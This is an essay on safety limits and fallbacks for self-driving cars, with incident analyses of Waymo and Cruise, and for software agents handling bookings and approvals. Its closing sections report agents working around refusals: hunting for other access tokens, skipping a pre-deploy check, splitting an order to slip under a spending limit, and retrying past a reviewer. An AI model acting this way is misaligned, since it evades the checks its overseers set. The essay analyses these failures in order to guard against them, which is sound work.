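Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In some, they gave the car a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and swerved from side to side. They put a foam car in its path, and the software stopped the real car just in front of it. In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the test car swerved onto the shoulder. The test car avoided a collision in every experiment. The experiments are good evidence that a real car can carry out the fallback manoeuvres, but the traffic was simple, and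 the other moving cars were simulated.

For denser traffic, they recorded a person driving a 17 km route near Munich and afterwards checked the driver's actions as if a planner had proposed them. They report the drive with the most interventions. The software verified 6,056 of 6,157 attempts, or 98.4%, and would have used the fallback in the other 101. Pek and Althoff examined each of those by hand:

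| Why verification failed | Attempts | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | justified |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the lane | 3 | justified |
| Software had no right-of-way rules | 33 | unjustified |
| Calculation error | 14 | unjustified |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | unjustified |

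Whether uncertainty about the surroundings justifies braking is debatable. The car should be cautious when its sensor data is uncertain, but a passenger might see nothing wrong. Counting those 18 attempts as unjustified would raise the unjustified share from 53% to 71%.

Pek also tested what happens when the planner ignores everyone else on the road. In two recorded situations, the left turn and one with a jaywalking pedestrian, the software still prevented a collision by using the fallback more often. The ride was rougher, with braking of up to 6 m/s² at the junction. The other road users in these tests followed their recorded paths, so the results can't show how real people would have reacted to a car that kept braking.

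### The limits of legal safety

In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020), Pek, Manzinger and colleagues call the guarantee "legal safety". A car is legally safe if it never causes an accident, whatever other people do within the traffic rules. If the software's model and measurements are right, a collision can happen only when someone else breaks a rule.

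Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which they may not. The same objection applies to legal safety, because people also break traffic laws. Unlike RSS, legal safety starts from written rules, which regulators can inspect and change, and covers every movement those rules permit.

In Pek's recording, a pedestrian looking at his phone stepped into the road when he wasn't supposed to. The default assumptions would have excluded that possibility from the prediction, so the car could have hit him and still counted as legally safe. Pek avoided this by removing the assumption that this pedestrian would stay off the road. He suggests that a separate prediction program could determine when to remove it, but the pedestrian's safety would then depend on that program detecting the danger in time.

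Leaving out a traffic rule is less dangerous than wrongly assuming that other drivers will obey one. To predict what another vehicle will do, the car starts with all the movements that vehicle could make and uses traffic rules to narrow them down. If a rule is missing, the car allows for more possibilities and drives more cautiously. This is why the missing right-of-way rules caused 33 false alarms in the Munich recording rather than a missed danger.

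### The operating area and IEEE 2846

Developers can make their assumptions more reliable by limiting where and when the car drives itself. These limits, which engineers call the operational design domain, specify the permitted roads, speeds, weather and other conditions. A car that stays on mapped city streets, for example, doesn't need to respond safely to traffic moving at 130 km/h.

The operating area has to cover what is happening around the car as well as the car's own position. In the Munich recording, a vehicle ahead turned into a parking area that wasn't on the map. The software could no longer match the vehicle to a lane, so it assumed the vehicle might drive anywhere. This vehicle caused all seven map-related failures, although the test car was still on its planned route.

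Assumptions about people can also be wrong inside the area. In the driving experiments, the prediction program used a maximum pedestrian speed of 2 m/s, a brisk walk, which someone running for a bus would exceed.

The standard IEEE 2846 is meant to make such assumptions consistent across the industry. According to IEEE, a professional association that publishes engineering standards, the 2022 version lists the minimum assumptions to make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users in a range of driving situations. For instance, a developer building a safety model has to consider how hard the car ahead might brake. IEEE added an amendment in 2025.

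The standard doesn't set a value for each number in every situation. IEEE's *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* (2024) describes ways to choose values, update them as a situation changes and check them against the safety model's resulting behavior. Following this guidance doesn't guarantee that the whole car is safe, because the sensors might miss a pedestrian or the brakes might fail.

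### Are the bounds too cautious for real traffic?

A self-driving car may be unable to drive if it has to prepare for every possibility. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) describes the extreme case, in which the software assumes that every nearby driver wants to hit the car. In dense traffic, the software would then predict a collision every few seconds.

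Less extreme assumptions also have drawbacks. In the earlier example, if the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly, the safe gap would grow from 43 m to 68 m. If each car is 5 m long, a lane moving at 20 m/s could carry about 1,500 cars an hour with the smaller gap and fewer than 1,000 with the larger one. Human drivers would also keep moving into the larger gap, forcing the rear car to slow down again.

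Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this trade-off is unavoidable. They want regulators to set reasonable values, so that everyone knows what a car may assume about others. The values could vary with the road surface and with whether a person or a computer is driving, since a computer usually reacts faster. This makes the trade-off public, but someone still has to decide how rare a case must be before the car may ignore it.

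Online verification also reduces the problem by allowing a path that isn't safe against every lawful movement for its whole length, as long as the car can still escape from it. In one of Pek's recordings, the car began to move in front of another vehicle that could lawfully have accelerated into the space. The software allowed this because the car could swerve back into its original lane. The other driver left enough room, so the car completed the lane change without using the fallback.

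The Munich recording gives a rough idea of how often such a system would interfere unnecessarily. The unjustified failures total about 12 seconds of a roughly 23-minute drive, and the longest lasted 1.75 seconds, enough to slow the car by about 30%. That seems tolerable for a prototype. But the software mainly lacked right-of-way rules, and the driver had right of way on most of the route, so the results might have been worse on a route with more junctions where the car had to give way.

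Pek also asked 31 people to try an adaptive cruise control system in a driving simulator, with and without the verification software. They felt significantly safer with the software in four of five dangerous highway situations, and rated it significantly more comfortable in three. However, only the verified system received information about cars cutting in, so some of the improvement may have come from that information rather than from verification.

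*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of driving software, describes traffic-rule checkers whose code researchers have proved correct, but finds that simpler monitors are still standard. One such monitor continuously checks the car's speed and its distance from other vehicles, and can brake or change the path when either passes a set threshold.

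## Do the limits hold in conditions nobody planned for?

A speed or distance threshold protects a car only in the conditions someone chose it for. Shields and RSS have the same weakness, because their safety guarantees hold only if the world behaves as the safety model describes.

How well a limit holds in a new condition depends on whether and how that condition differs from the safety model. Shields have done well in situations that are new to the agent but still fit the model, such as a familiar kind of obstacle in an unfamiliar place. They can fail when a quantity falls outside the range the model allows, as when brakes are weaker than expected. A condition can also involve something the model leaves out, which the shields' proofs don't cover, or something the sensors misread.

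### New situations that fit the model

Bastani (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding*, trained an agent to move a simulated cart slowly to the right while balancing a pole on top. The pole had to stay within 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, of upright. Whenever the learned policy proposes an action, a shield simulates that action and then a backup policy that tries to bring the cart to rest with the pole balanced. If the backup would succeed within 100 steps without the pole tipping too far, the shield allows the action. Otherwise the backup takes over until the learned policy proposes an action that passes this check.

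Bastani trained the agent on 200-step runs, and at that length it was perfectly safe even without a shield. When he extended the runs to 1,000 steps, the unshielded agent still covered a good distance, but the share of its time spent in safe states fell to essentially zero. The shielded agent remained in safe states 100% of the time.

Only the runs got longer, while the cart, the pole and the physics stayed the same, though Bastani calls this a change in the environment. The agent had apparently learned a way of moving that kept the pole up for about as long as its training runs lasted. The shield used an accurate simulator to repeat its check at every step, so the length of the run didn't affect it. This is good evidence that a shield can protect an agent whose training no longer fits its situation, but it doesn't show what happens when the simulator is wrong, because the method assumes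 known physics and accurate sensors.

A simpler backup policy that could only hold the cart near its balance point was just as safe but less useful, because the cart hardly moved.

Jin and colleagues added new obstacles to their agent's grid with the gap between simulation and reality in mind. Their shield could prevent collisions with these obstacles because its safety model included them. They used no physical robot, so the test covers a changed map but not worn motors or slippery floors.

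Moving obstacles are harder even when the model of them is correct. Jin and colleagues give the example of an obstacle that can move one cell at a time. After three steps, it could be in any of 25 cells, more than half of their grid. A shield that ruled out all 25 would keep the agent safe but leave it few places to go.

### Quantities outside their assumed bounds

The cart heading for a wall at 10 m shows what happens when a number in the model is wrong. At 5 m and 4 m/s, the shield verified full braking because it assumed that the brakes would deliver 2 m/s². Suppose the track is wet and they deliver only 1.5 m/s²:

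| Time | What the shield predicts | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 5 m, moving at 4 m/s | 5 m, moving at 4 m/s |
| After 1 s | 8 m, moving at 2 m/s | 8.25 m, moving at 2.5 m/s |
| After 2 s | 9 m, stopped | 10 m, moving at 1 m/s |

With these brakes the cart can't stop before 10.33 m, so it hits the wall at 1 m/s. Repeating the shield's check after one second doesn't reveal the problem. The cart is then at 8.25 m and moving at 2.5 m/s, and the formula still gives a stopping point of 9.81 m because it uses the wrong braking figure.

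The shield can tolerate a small error if the cart has room to spare. From 5 m, braking of at least 1.6 m/s² would have been enough. But a shield that interferes as little as possible lets the cart reach states with no spare room. At 6 m and 4 m/s, full braking at the assumed rate would stop the cart exactly at the wall, so any weaker braking would cause a collision.

A wrong braking figure causes a similar failure in RSS. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, cutting the rear car's braking from 4 to 2 m/s² raises the gap it needs from about 43 m to about 101 m. If the rear car kept the 43 m gap but its brakes were half as strong as expected, it would hit the stopped car in front at about 15 m/s, or 55 km/h.

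Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found many reasons why the numbers in RSS might be wrong on real roads. Brakes work less well when they are overheated, wet or worn. Gravity lengthens the stopping distance on a downhill road, and on a bend the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car. The car in front may also brake harder than expected because its owner has fitted better brakes or tyres. Measuring a road's average grip isn't enough, because the front car might brake on a strip that traffic has cleared of snow while the car behind, slightly to one side, has its tyres on ice.

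They calculated the gap needed at 25 m/s (90 km/h) for different combinations of braking. These are their figures for a front car that can brake at up to 1 g, or 9.8 m/s²:

| Braking the rear car can guarantee | Gap it needs |
|---|---|
| 0.6 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.4 g | 70.3 m |
| 0.3 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.1 g | 338.2 m |
| 0.05 g | 695.3 m |

A car that always allowed for ice would have to stay almost 700 m behind the next one, even on a dry summer day. Koopman and colleagues therefore propose dividing the operating area into many smaller ones, each with its own limits on road grip, slope and other conditions. Engineers could prove a following distance safe for each area and test its worst case on a track. The car would switch between areas as conditions changed. In near-freezing weather with a bridge ahead, it would switch to the limits for ice before any sensor had detected ice. If a ball rolled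 into the street, the car would switch to a very low speed, because a child might follow the ball.

The proofs then depend on the car selecting the right set of limits. Koopman and colleagues accept that their method doesn't remove the uncertainty about that choice, but argue that it is easier to handle separately from the proofs. That seems right, though they left the mathematics of switching between sets to future work and didn't test the method on a road. One of them worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye and funded the research, so they had little reason to exaggerate the difficulties.

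They also found that the original RSS formula can fail when the front vehicle has the weaker brakes. Suppose a lorry can brake at 4 m/s² at most, while the car behind it can brake at 8 m/s². With the other values from the earlier example, the original formula requires no gap, but the car needs about 2.4 m because it may still be speeding up when the lorry starts to slow down. The corrected formula covers such cases.

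### Things the model leaves out

A shield checks only the results that its safety model allows, so something missing from the model can produce a result that the shield never checked. The safety proof is still mathematically valid, but it assumes that the model includes every possible result. When that assumption is false, the proof no longer implies anything about the real system.

Suppose someone has left a crate on the cart's track at 8 m, and the cart has no sensor that can detect it. If the cart brakes fully from 5 m at 4 m/s, it would stop at 9 m on a clear track, as the formula predicts, so it hits the crate at 2 m/s. The brakes worked, and more careful arithmetic wouldn't have prevented the collision because the formula doesn't account for the crate.

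The shield can allow for sensor errors if they have a known maximum size. If the cart's position reading can be wrong by up to half a metre, the shield can treat the wall as half a metre closer. That margin won't correct the error when a camera system fails to recognise an object.

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes "perception contracts", which attempt to extend safety proofs to vehicles that rely on cameras. Researchers prove that a vehicle will be safe if its neural network's errors stay within certain bounds, then estimate from data how reliably the network meets those bounds. This gives a statistical guarantee. The approach is sensible, but the estimate depends on which conditions the data covers, so a network that meets its bounds in 99.9% of sampled images may do much worse in a kind of fog that nobody sampled.

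Engineers can add hazards to the model as they think of them, but there will always be more to add. Koopman and colleagues give examples of events that would break RSS's assumptions, such as a boulder landing in front of the lead car or a lorry spilling its cargo of slime eels across the road.

### Shields that learn while they run

An adaptive shield corrects its safety model with data it collects during use. Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020) built an early one for traffic lights in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*. It tracked how queues changed at a junction, regularly re-estimated the probabilities in its model and computed a new shield. When a simulated accident on the highway sent traffic onto smaller roads, traffic kept flowing with the shield but jammed without it. The shield was designed to balance queues and reduce waiting, so the simulation tested performance under changed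 conditions, not crash prevention.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, offer a guarantee for shields that learn. In one of their examples, a train has to stop before a certain point, but it doesn't respond exactly as commanded. If the controller asks for an acceleration u, the train's real acceleration is:

θu + φ

Here θ and φ are unknown constants. The shield starts with cautious bounds on both and narrows them as it measures the train's real acceleration, so over time the train can start braking later.

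The same idea works for the cart. Suppose each measurement of its braking has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.3 m/s². The designers accept a one-in-a-million chance of overestimating the brakes. After n measurements, the shield can rely on:

guaranteed braking = average measurement − 4.75 × 0.3/√n

If a single measurement gives a deceleration of 2 m/s², the shield can rely on only 0.57 m/s², so it has to allow about 14 m to stop from 4 m/s. If 100 measurements average 2 m/s², it can rely on 1.86 m/s² and allow 4.3 m.

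Feng and colleagues take care that the learning doesn't undermine the guarantee. Each improved limit uses up part of a "safety budget", the total chance of failure that the designers will tolerate. Once the budget is gone, the limits stop changing and the shield continues to work. The agent must also decide how to weight the measurements before seeing them. Otherwise, it could discard the bad ones and make the brakes look better than they are.

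Feng and colleagues' theorem applies only to what they call a compatible environment. The model must correctly describe every change that can follow an action, the measurement errors must have the distribution the designers specified, and the limits the shield starts with must be true. Otherwise, they say, the shield can't provide any safety guarantee.

Rain would make the cart's environment incompatible with a model that treats braking as constant. If the shield has learned to rely on braking of 1.86 m/s² and the brakes then drop to 1.5 m/s², it won't return to a more cautious figure, because a limit on a constant can only get tighter in this framework. At 4 m/s, it would let the cart wait until about the 5.7 m mark to brake fully, and the cart would not stop until about the 11 m mark. The designers could avoid this with a model in which braking varies. Feng and colleagues do something similar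 for a train on unknown slopes, but they have to assume a maximum rate at which the slope can change.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes a shield that needs less information at the start but gives weaker guarantees. The designers list every possible result of each action in advance, and the shield learns how likely each one is. It greatly reduced unsafe behavior in two of five simulated tasks. In one, where an agent had to collect rewards near a gravity well, the agent's final policy was unsafe in 99.2% of runs without a shield and about 4% with one. In the other, which had a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one, the rate fell from 40.1% to zero.

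The second result depended on how far ahead the shield looked. Each road took 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent chose the dangerous road and was unsafe in 40.1% of runs, as if it had no shield. In the gravity task, raising the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe runs from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the agent's average reward from 24.6 to 1.2.

More caution about the unknown doesn't always make an agent safer. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, the final policy remained unsafe in about 8% of runs. The agent had found a flawed route early and collected a lot of data about it. The shield treated less explored routes as riskier, so it kept the agent on the flawed one even though a safer one may have existed.

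None of these five worlds changed while the agent was in them. The experiments are good evidence that a shield can learn missing probabilities, but they didn't test whether it would detect a change in them. The shield also assigns probabilities only to results on the designers' list. A result that nobody listed keeps a probability of zero in the model, however often it happens.

### Can a system detect that its assumptions have failed?

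The simplest method is to compare predictions with measurements. The cart's shield predicted a speed of 2 m/s after one second of braking, but on the wet track it would have measured 2.5 m/s if it had checked. That would have revealed the weak brakes one second before the collision. But the cart was already braking as hard as it could, so detecting the problem then would not have prevented the collision.

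The same test is more useful when there is room to spare. If the cart had braked fully for one second at 0 m, it would have reached 3.25 m at 2.5 m/s. It would then have had 6.75 m left and needed only about 2.1 m to stop. Koopman and colleagues suggest that cars could test their brakes occasionally for this reason, though they say engineers still have to work out how often. A brake test also measures grip only on the stretch of road where it happens, and the next stretch might be icy.

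Random measurement errors make it hard to choose a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose a car compares prediction and measurement ten times a second, and random error exceeds the threshold only once in a million comparisons. One car would then have a false alarm about every 28 hours of driving, and a fleet of 1,000 cars would have one about every 100 seconds. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

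A comparison like this can show that a model is wrong, but not that it is complete. In the crate example, every position and speed matched the prediction until impact. Software can sometimes detect that an observation doesn't fit any of its categories, as it did when a vehicle left the mapped area in the Munich recording. That worked only because the sensors had detected the vehicle, which gave the software something to compare with the map.

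A system can often detect that a number has drifted out of range if it measures something the number affects and has time to respond, but it cannot detect an object or event that leaves no trace in its measurements. Software that mistakes one thing for another may also assign high confidence to the wrong answer.

### Waymo's record on public roads

Self-driving taxis encounter more unplanned conditions than any simulator contains. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes with serious injuries were 95% less frequent. The figures include crashes that were someone else's fault.

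Waymo calculated these numbers itself, but from crash reports it must file with the federal government, and other researchers can repeat the analysis. Comparing the numbers with human crash rates takes some judgement. For example, people don't report every crash to the police, so Waymo adjusts the human injury rate for an estimated 32% that go unreported. That adjustment is too small to explain an 82% gap.

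Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study of about 50 million earlier miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers across four markets, but a higher crash rate than human drivers in Austin. Quartz (2026) reports that the cars drive only on city roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways, where its cars had their most public failures of 2026.

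Waymo cars in the Phoenix area drove past signs for closed ramps and into construction zones once on April 11 and five times on April 19, according to The Washington Times (2026). On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure. Waymo paused its freeway rides that month and recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that freeway driving resumed in July.

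On November 5, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo says the November construction zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

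Construction zones are a foreseeable hazard, and by November Waymo had spent months working on them. CBS News reports in *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* that the new incidents came after the company had made corrections for the ones in May. Software designed to handle construction zones in general can still fail on a particular arrangement of cones, signs and lorries.

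It isn't clear exactly what went wrong. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, attributes the spring incidents to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". If a car didn't recognise the zone, no rule about construction zones could have kept it out. If it did but put avoiding other traffic first, the fault lay in how the software ranked two known dangers, which engineers can correct without better sensors. The November cars may have had either problem, or a new one.

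Flooded roads caused similar trouble. A separate recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, describes an empty Waymo that came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road on April 20. In May, the company paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets. Koopman and colleagues had put flooding on their list of road conditions seven years earlier.

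A low average crash rate doesn't rule out failures like these. The average covers mostly ordinary driving, and a car that enters a closed lane without hurting anyone doesn't affect an injury rate. The failures also tend to come in groups. When one human driver misreads a set of cones, the next will probably read them correctly, but Waymo's cars run much the same software, so seven of them made the mistake on one day. Millions of uneventful miles are therefore weaker evidence of how the cars will handle an unusual condition than they would be if each car's mistakes were independent.

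The crash record and the freeway ban both reflect the whole service, including its maps, sensors, driving software and choice of roads, so neither isolates the effect of a safe-action filter. A filter that blocks dangerous manoeuvres might account for much of the low injury rate, or very little of it. The cars could have entered the road closures because such a filter failed, received the wrong information or was not designed to enforce closures. Measuring what a filter adds would require running the same driving software with and without it in the same conditions, as Bastani did with the cart and pole.

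## What if stopping or asking for help is unsafe?

When a limit blocks an action, the agent needs a fallback. The cart brakes, the test car in Munich follows its fallback manoeuvre, and the toner assistant waits for the manager. The limit ensures safety only if the fallback is safe. The cart's proof, for instance, assumes that a stopped cart is safe because nothing in the safety model can hit it. If the track crossed a railway line, full braking could leave the cart in front of a train, and the cart would still count as safe under the proof.

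Engineers call a self-driving car's fallback state a "minimal risk condition". *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) argues that the name overstates how safe that state is. The standard that defines the term requires a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily the least risky option available.

### The Cruise crash

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, gave its cars several fallbacks. A car with a minor fault could finish its shift. With a worse fault, it pulled over or slowed down while steering away from junctions. If the main driving system failed completely, the car stopped in its lane. After a collision, separate software chose between pulling over and staying where it was, based on what the car had hit, which side had taken the impact and how severe the impact seemed.

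On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. Cruise (2024) released an outside investigation with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which gives this sequence:

| Time after the Cruise car hit her | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The car was moving at 18.6 mph and had just begun to brake |
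| 0.23 s | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 s | It stopped |
| 1.83 s | It began to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 s | Its software detected a mismatch in wheel rotation and began another stop |
| 8.8 s | It came to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

The software had recorded a side collision. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software calculated that she was beside the car instead of in front of it. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side collision was to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software didn't classify the spot as a place to stop.

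The software already treated every unidentified object as a possible person, so more caution about what the car had hit would not have helped. Exponent found no hardware or software fault that contributed to the crash. The fallback ran as designed, but the car's picture of the scene was wrong.

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), pulling over after a collision was meant to minimise danger and disruption. That makes sense after a scrape with another car, when staying in traffic risks a second crash. But pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car, where its sensors were least able to detect a person.

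In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), Koopman argues that before a car moves after a crash, it should know where every vulnerable person is, including anyone who might be underneath it. In the Cruise crash, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman says that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have influenced the design.

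Exponent thought the first impact might have been unavoidable, but Koopman uses Exponent's braking figures to argue that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked as soon as the pedestrian entered its lane. The dragging is easier to judge, because Exponent accepted that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Cruise recalled the collision software in 950 cars and said that, with the update, the car in the crash would have stayed where it was. It estimated that the flaw could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over 5 million miles before the crash, so ordinary road testing would probably not have exposed the problem.

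### The San Francisco blackout

Two years later, Waymo's cars caused problems by stopping. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

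The cars coped fairly well at first, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but the requests piled up as the blackout continued into the evening. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that more than 1,500 cars stalled for two minutes or longer. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, at least three got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters heading to two fires, one of which had caused the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once waited 53 minutes for an answer.

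This can happen even to a team that normally has plenty of staff. Waymo told the city in March 2026 that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars. Suppose all 70 are working, each car asks for help once an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. Then 50 requests arrive each minute and keep only 25 operators busy. But if 1,500 cars ask at the same moment, the last one waits almost 11 minutes. The request rate and handling time are invented, but any team sized for requests that arrive independently will struggle when they arrive together.

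The order in which operators answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith notes that some of the stranded cars were blocking others, so operators might have had to free particular cars first. He speculates that a poor system for sorting requests could have lengthened the delays well beyond what a staff shortage would cause.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the blackout looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. The two are hard to separate, because the cars' software determined when they asked for help, and Waymo's main fix was to change that software. The company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars don't need to contact remote staff at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also introduced a system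 for ranking operational problems by urgency, gave its emergency-line staff more training and said it had improved staffing for major incidents, though it wouldn't say how many people it had added.

The software change is sensible because the cars had already crossed so many dark junctions. But it removes a second opinion that Waymo originally thought worth having, and it deals with only one kind of emergency. An earthquake could put out the signals, damage the roads and cut the phone network at the same time, leaving the cars on unfamiliar streets with no one to ask. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, Koopman says regulators should demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake.

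Unplanned conditions often affect every system in an area at once, so human help is scarcest when the most systems need it. This could happen to software agents too. If a popular online shop redesigns its checkout overnight, every assistant that buys there may get stuck at the same step. Suppose 2,000 of them refer the problem to an operator with ten support workers, and each case takes six minutes. The last customer waits 20 hours. Sending one answer to all 2,000 assistants, as Waymo did with its message to its fleet, would be much faster, but any mistake in that answer would also reach every assistant.

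### A booking left half changed

Refusing a tool call may be unsafe if the agent has already completed part of a task, even though refusing seems safe because nothing happens.

Suppose the office manager asks an assistant to move a hotel booking from Tuesday to Wednesday, and the permission check limits total spending on the trip to $500. The Tuesday room cost $280 and is refundable. The Wednesday room costs $310.

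If the assistant books the new room first, the total would briefly reach $590, so the check blocks the booking, but the traveller still has the Tuesday room. If the assistant cancels first, the total falls to zero and the limit allows the new room. But if the price jumps to $520 in the meantime, the check blocks the booking and the traveller has no room. The spending limit therefore pushes the assistant towards the riskier order.

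The operator could let the total rise to $600 while a refundable booking is waiting to be cancelled. Better still, the hotel might offer a single "change booking" function that either completes the change or leaves the old booking unchanged. A check that looked ahead, as the cart's shield does, would prevent the assistant from cancelling the old room until it had booked a new one.

Undoing the cancellation may not work, because the hotel could have sold the room to someone else. Rebooking the room is also a new purchase, which needs its own permission.

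### When nobody answers

Suppose the toner assistant asks the manager at 4:40 p.m. on Friday for permission to use a new supplier, whose deadline for weekend delivery is 5 p.m. The manager is on a plane. An unanswered request has the same effect as a refusal, so the office has no toner on Monday. That is a nuisance, but not getting an answer could be expensive if the assistant were renewing an insurance policy that ends at midnight.

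Treating silence as approval would avoid missed deadlines but create a worse problem, because an attacker could time a planted instruction to take effect while the manager was asleep. It is safer for the manager to choose a default in advance, such as paying the regular supplier a little more or asking a colleague. The policy should permit that default whether or not anyone replies, so that the assistant never gains permissions because someone failed to respond.

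If the manager approves the order on Monday, the price may have changed or someone may have already bought toner, so the software should check the order again before placing it.

Current products differ in what they do when the user is away. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT* says that a task needing approval pauses until the user reviews it. That suits a weekly summary better than an insurance renewal, which could lapse during the wait. Claude Code's "dontAsk" mode never waits and refuses any action that would otherwise need a prompt, apart from some that an installed extension can approve. For scheduled tasks in Claude Cowork, users choose the approval mode when they create the task.

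### Looking for another way

An agent that receives a refusal often tries something else, which is frequently what the user wants. Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI found that Codex reached an acceptable solution after more than half of the refusals it received. They also note that an agent built to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as another obstacle.

Anthropic gives two examples from its own records. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. Another tried to deploy software, failed a preliminary check and reran the command with an option that skipped the check. The toner assistant could similarly split a refused $540 order into two $270 orders, which would work if the check applied to each order separately.

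Both companies tell their agents not to work around a refusal. OpenAI's *Auto-review* says that Codex is given the reason for the refusal and told to continue only with a "materially safer alternative", or else stop and ask the user. If the reviewer times out, Codex is told that the timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The user can approve one exact action that the reviewer refused, but the reviewer still checks the retry and may refuse it again.

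These instructions depend on the model following them, so a limit on repeated attempts is useful as well. Suppose a reviewer misses one dangerous action in ten and judges each attempt independently. The chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is:

1 − 0.9ⁿ

That is 27% for three attempts and 88% for twenty. Real attempts are not independent, since a reviewer that blocks a deletion will often block a reworded version too. But an agent that can keep trying still has a better chance of getting past the reviewer.

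Codex ends the current turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Claude Code returns to asking the user after repeated refusals, but an unattended run may have nobody to ask. In March 2026, Anthropic said Claude Code ended such runs. According to its current documentation, Claude skips the refused action and keeps working. This lets a long job continue after a few false alarms, but gives an agent more chances to get a dangerous action past the classifier. If Anthropic's server fails to return a decision, Claude Code refuses the action and can stop the turn after ten such failures in a row.

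Which fallback is safest depends on what the agent has already done and what will happen while it waits:

| Fallback | When it is safe | When it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse and continue | The remaining work doesn't depend on the refused step | The agent has already cancelled the old hotel room |
| Undo earlier steps | Each step is reversible and nobody has acted on it | The hotel has resold the room |
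| Pause | Waiting does no harm | An insurance policy ends at midnight |
| Hand over to a person | Someone has the time and information to decide | Thousands of agents need help at once |
| End the session | The unfinished work is harmless as it stands | Nobody learns that the traveller has no room |

An operator can combine these. If the hotel assistant has cancelled one room and can't book another, it could stop spending money, keep searching for rooms within the limit, and message both the manager and the traveller. Ending the session then would prevent further mistakes by the assistant, but someone would still have to find the traveller a room.

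## Can safe-action methods work for email, files and payments?

A permission check that predicted the results of actions, as the cart's shield does, could prevent the hotel assistant from making harmful tool calls, but only if someone could model the consequences of those calls well enough.

### How a software agent differs from a car

| | Self-driving car | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Positions and speeds of nearby road users, which sensors estimate | Balances, files and past tool calls, which software can look up, plus what people know and want, which it can't |
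| Action | Steering, accelerating and braking | A tool call, including any text the agent writes |
| Safety model | Equations of motion and assumptions about other drivers | A description of what each tool call can change |
| Definition of harm | Mainly a collision | Lost money or data, a leak, a misleading message |
| Opponent | Mostly careless or unpredictable road users | Sometimes an attacker looking for gaps in the limits |
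| Fallback | Brake, swerve or pull over | Refuse, pause, ask a person or undo earlier steps |

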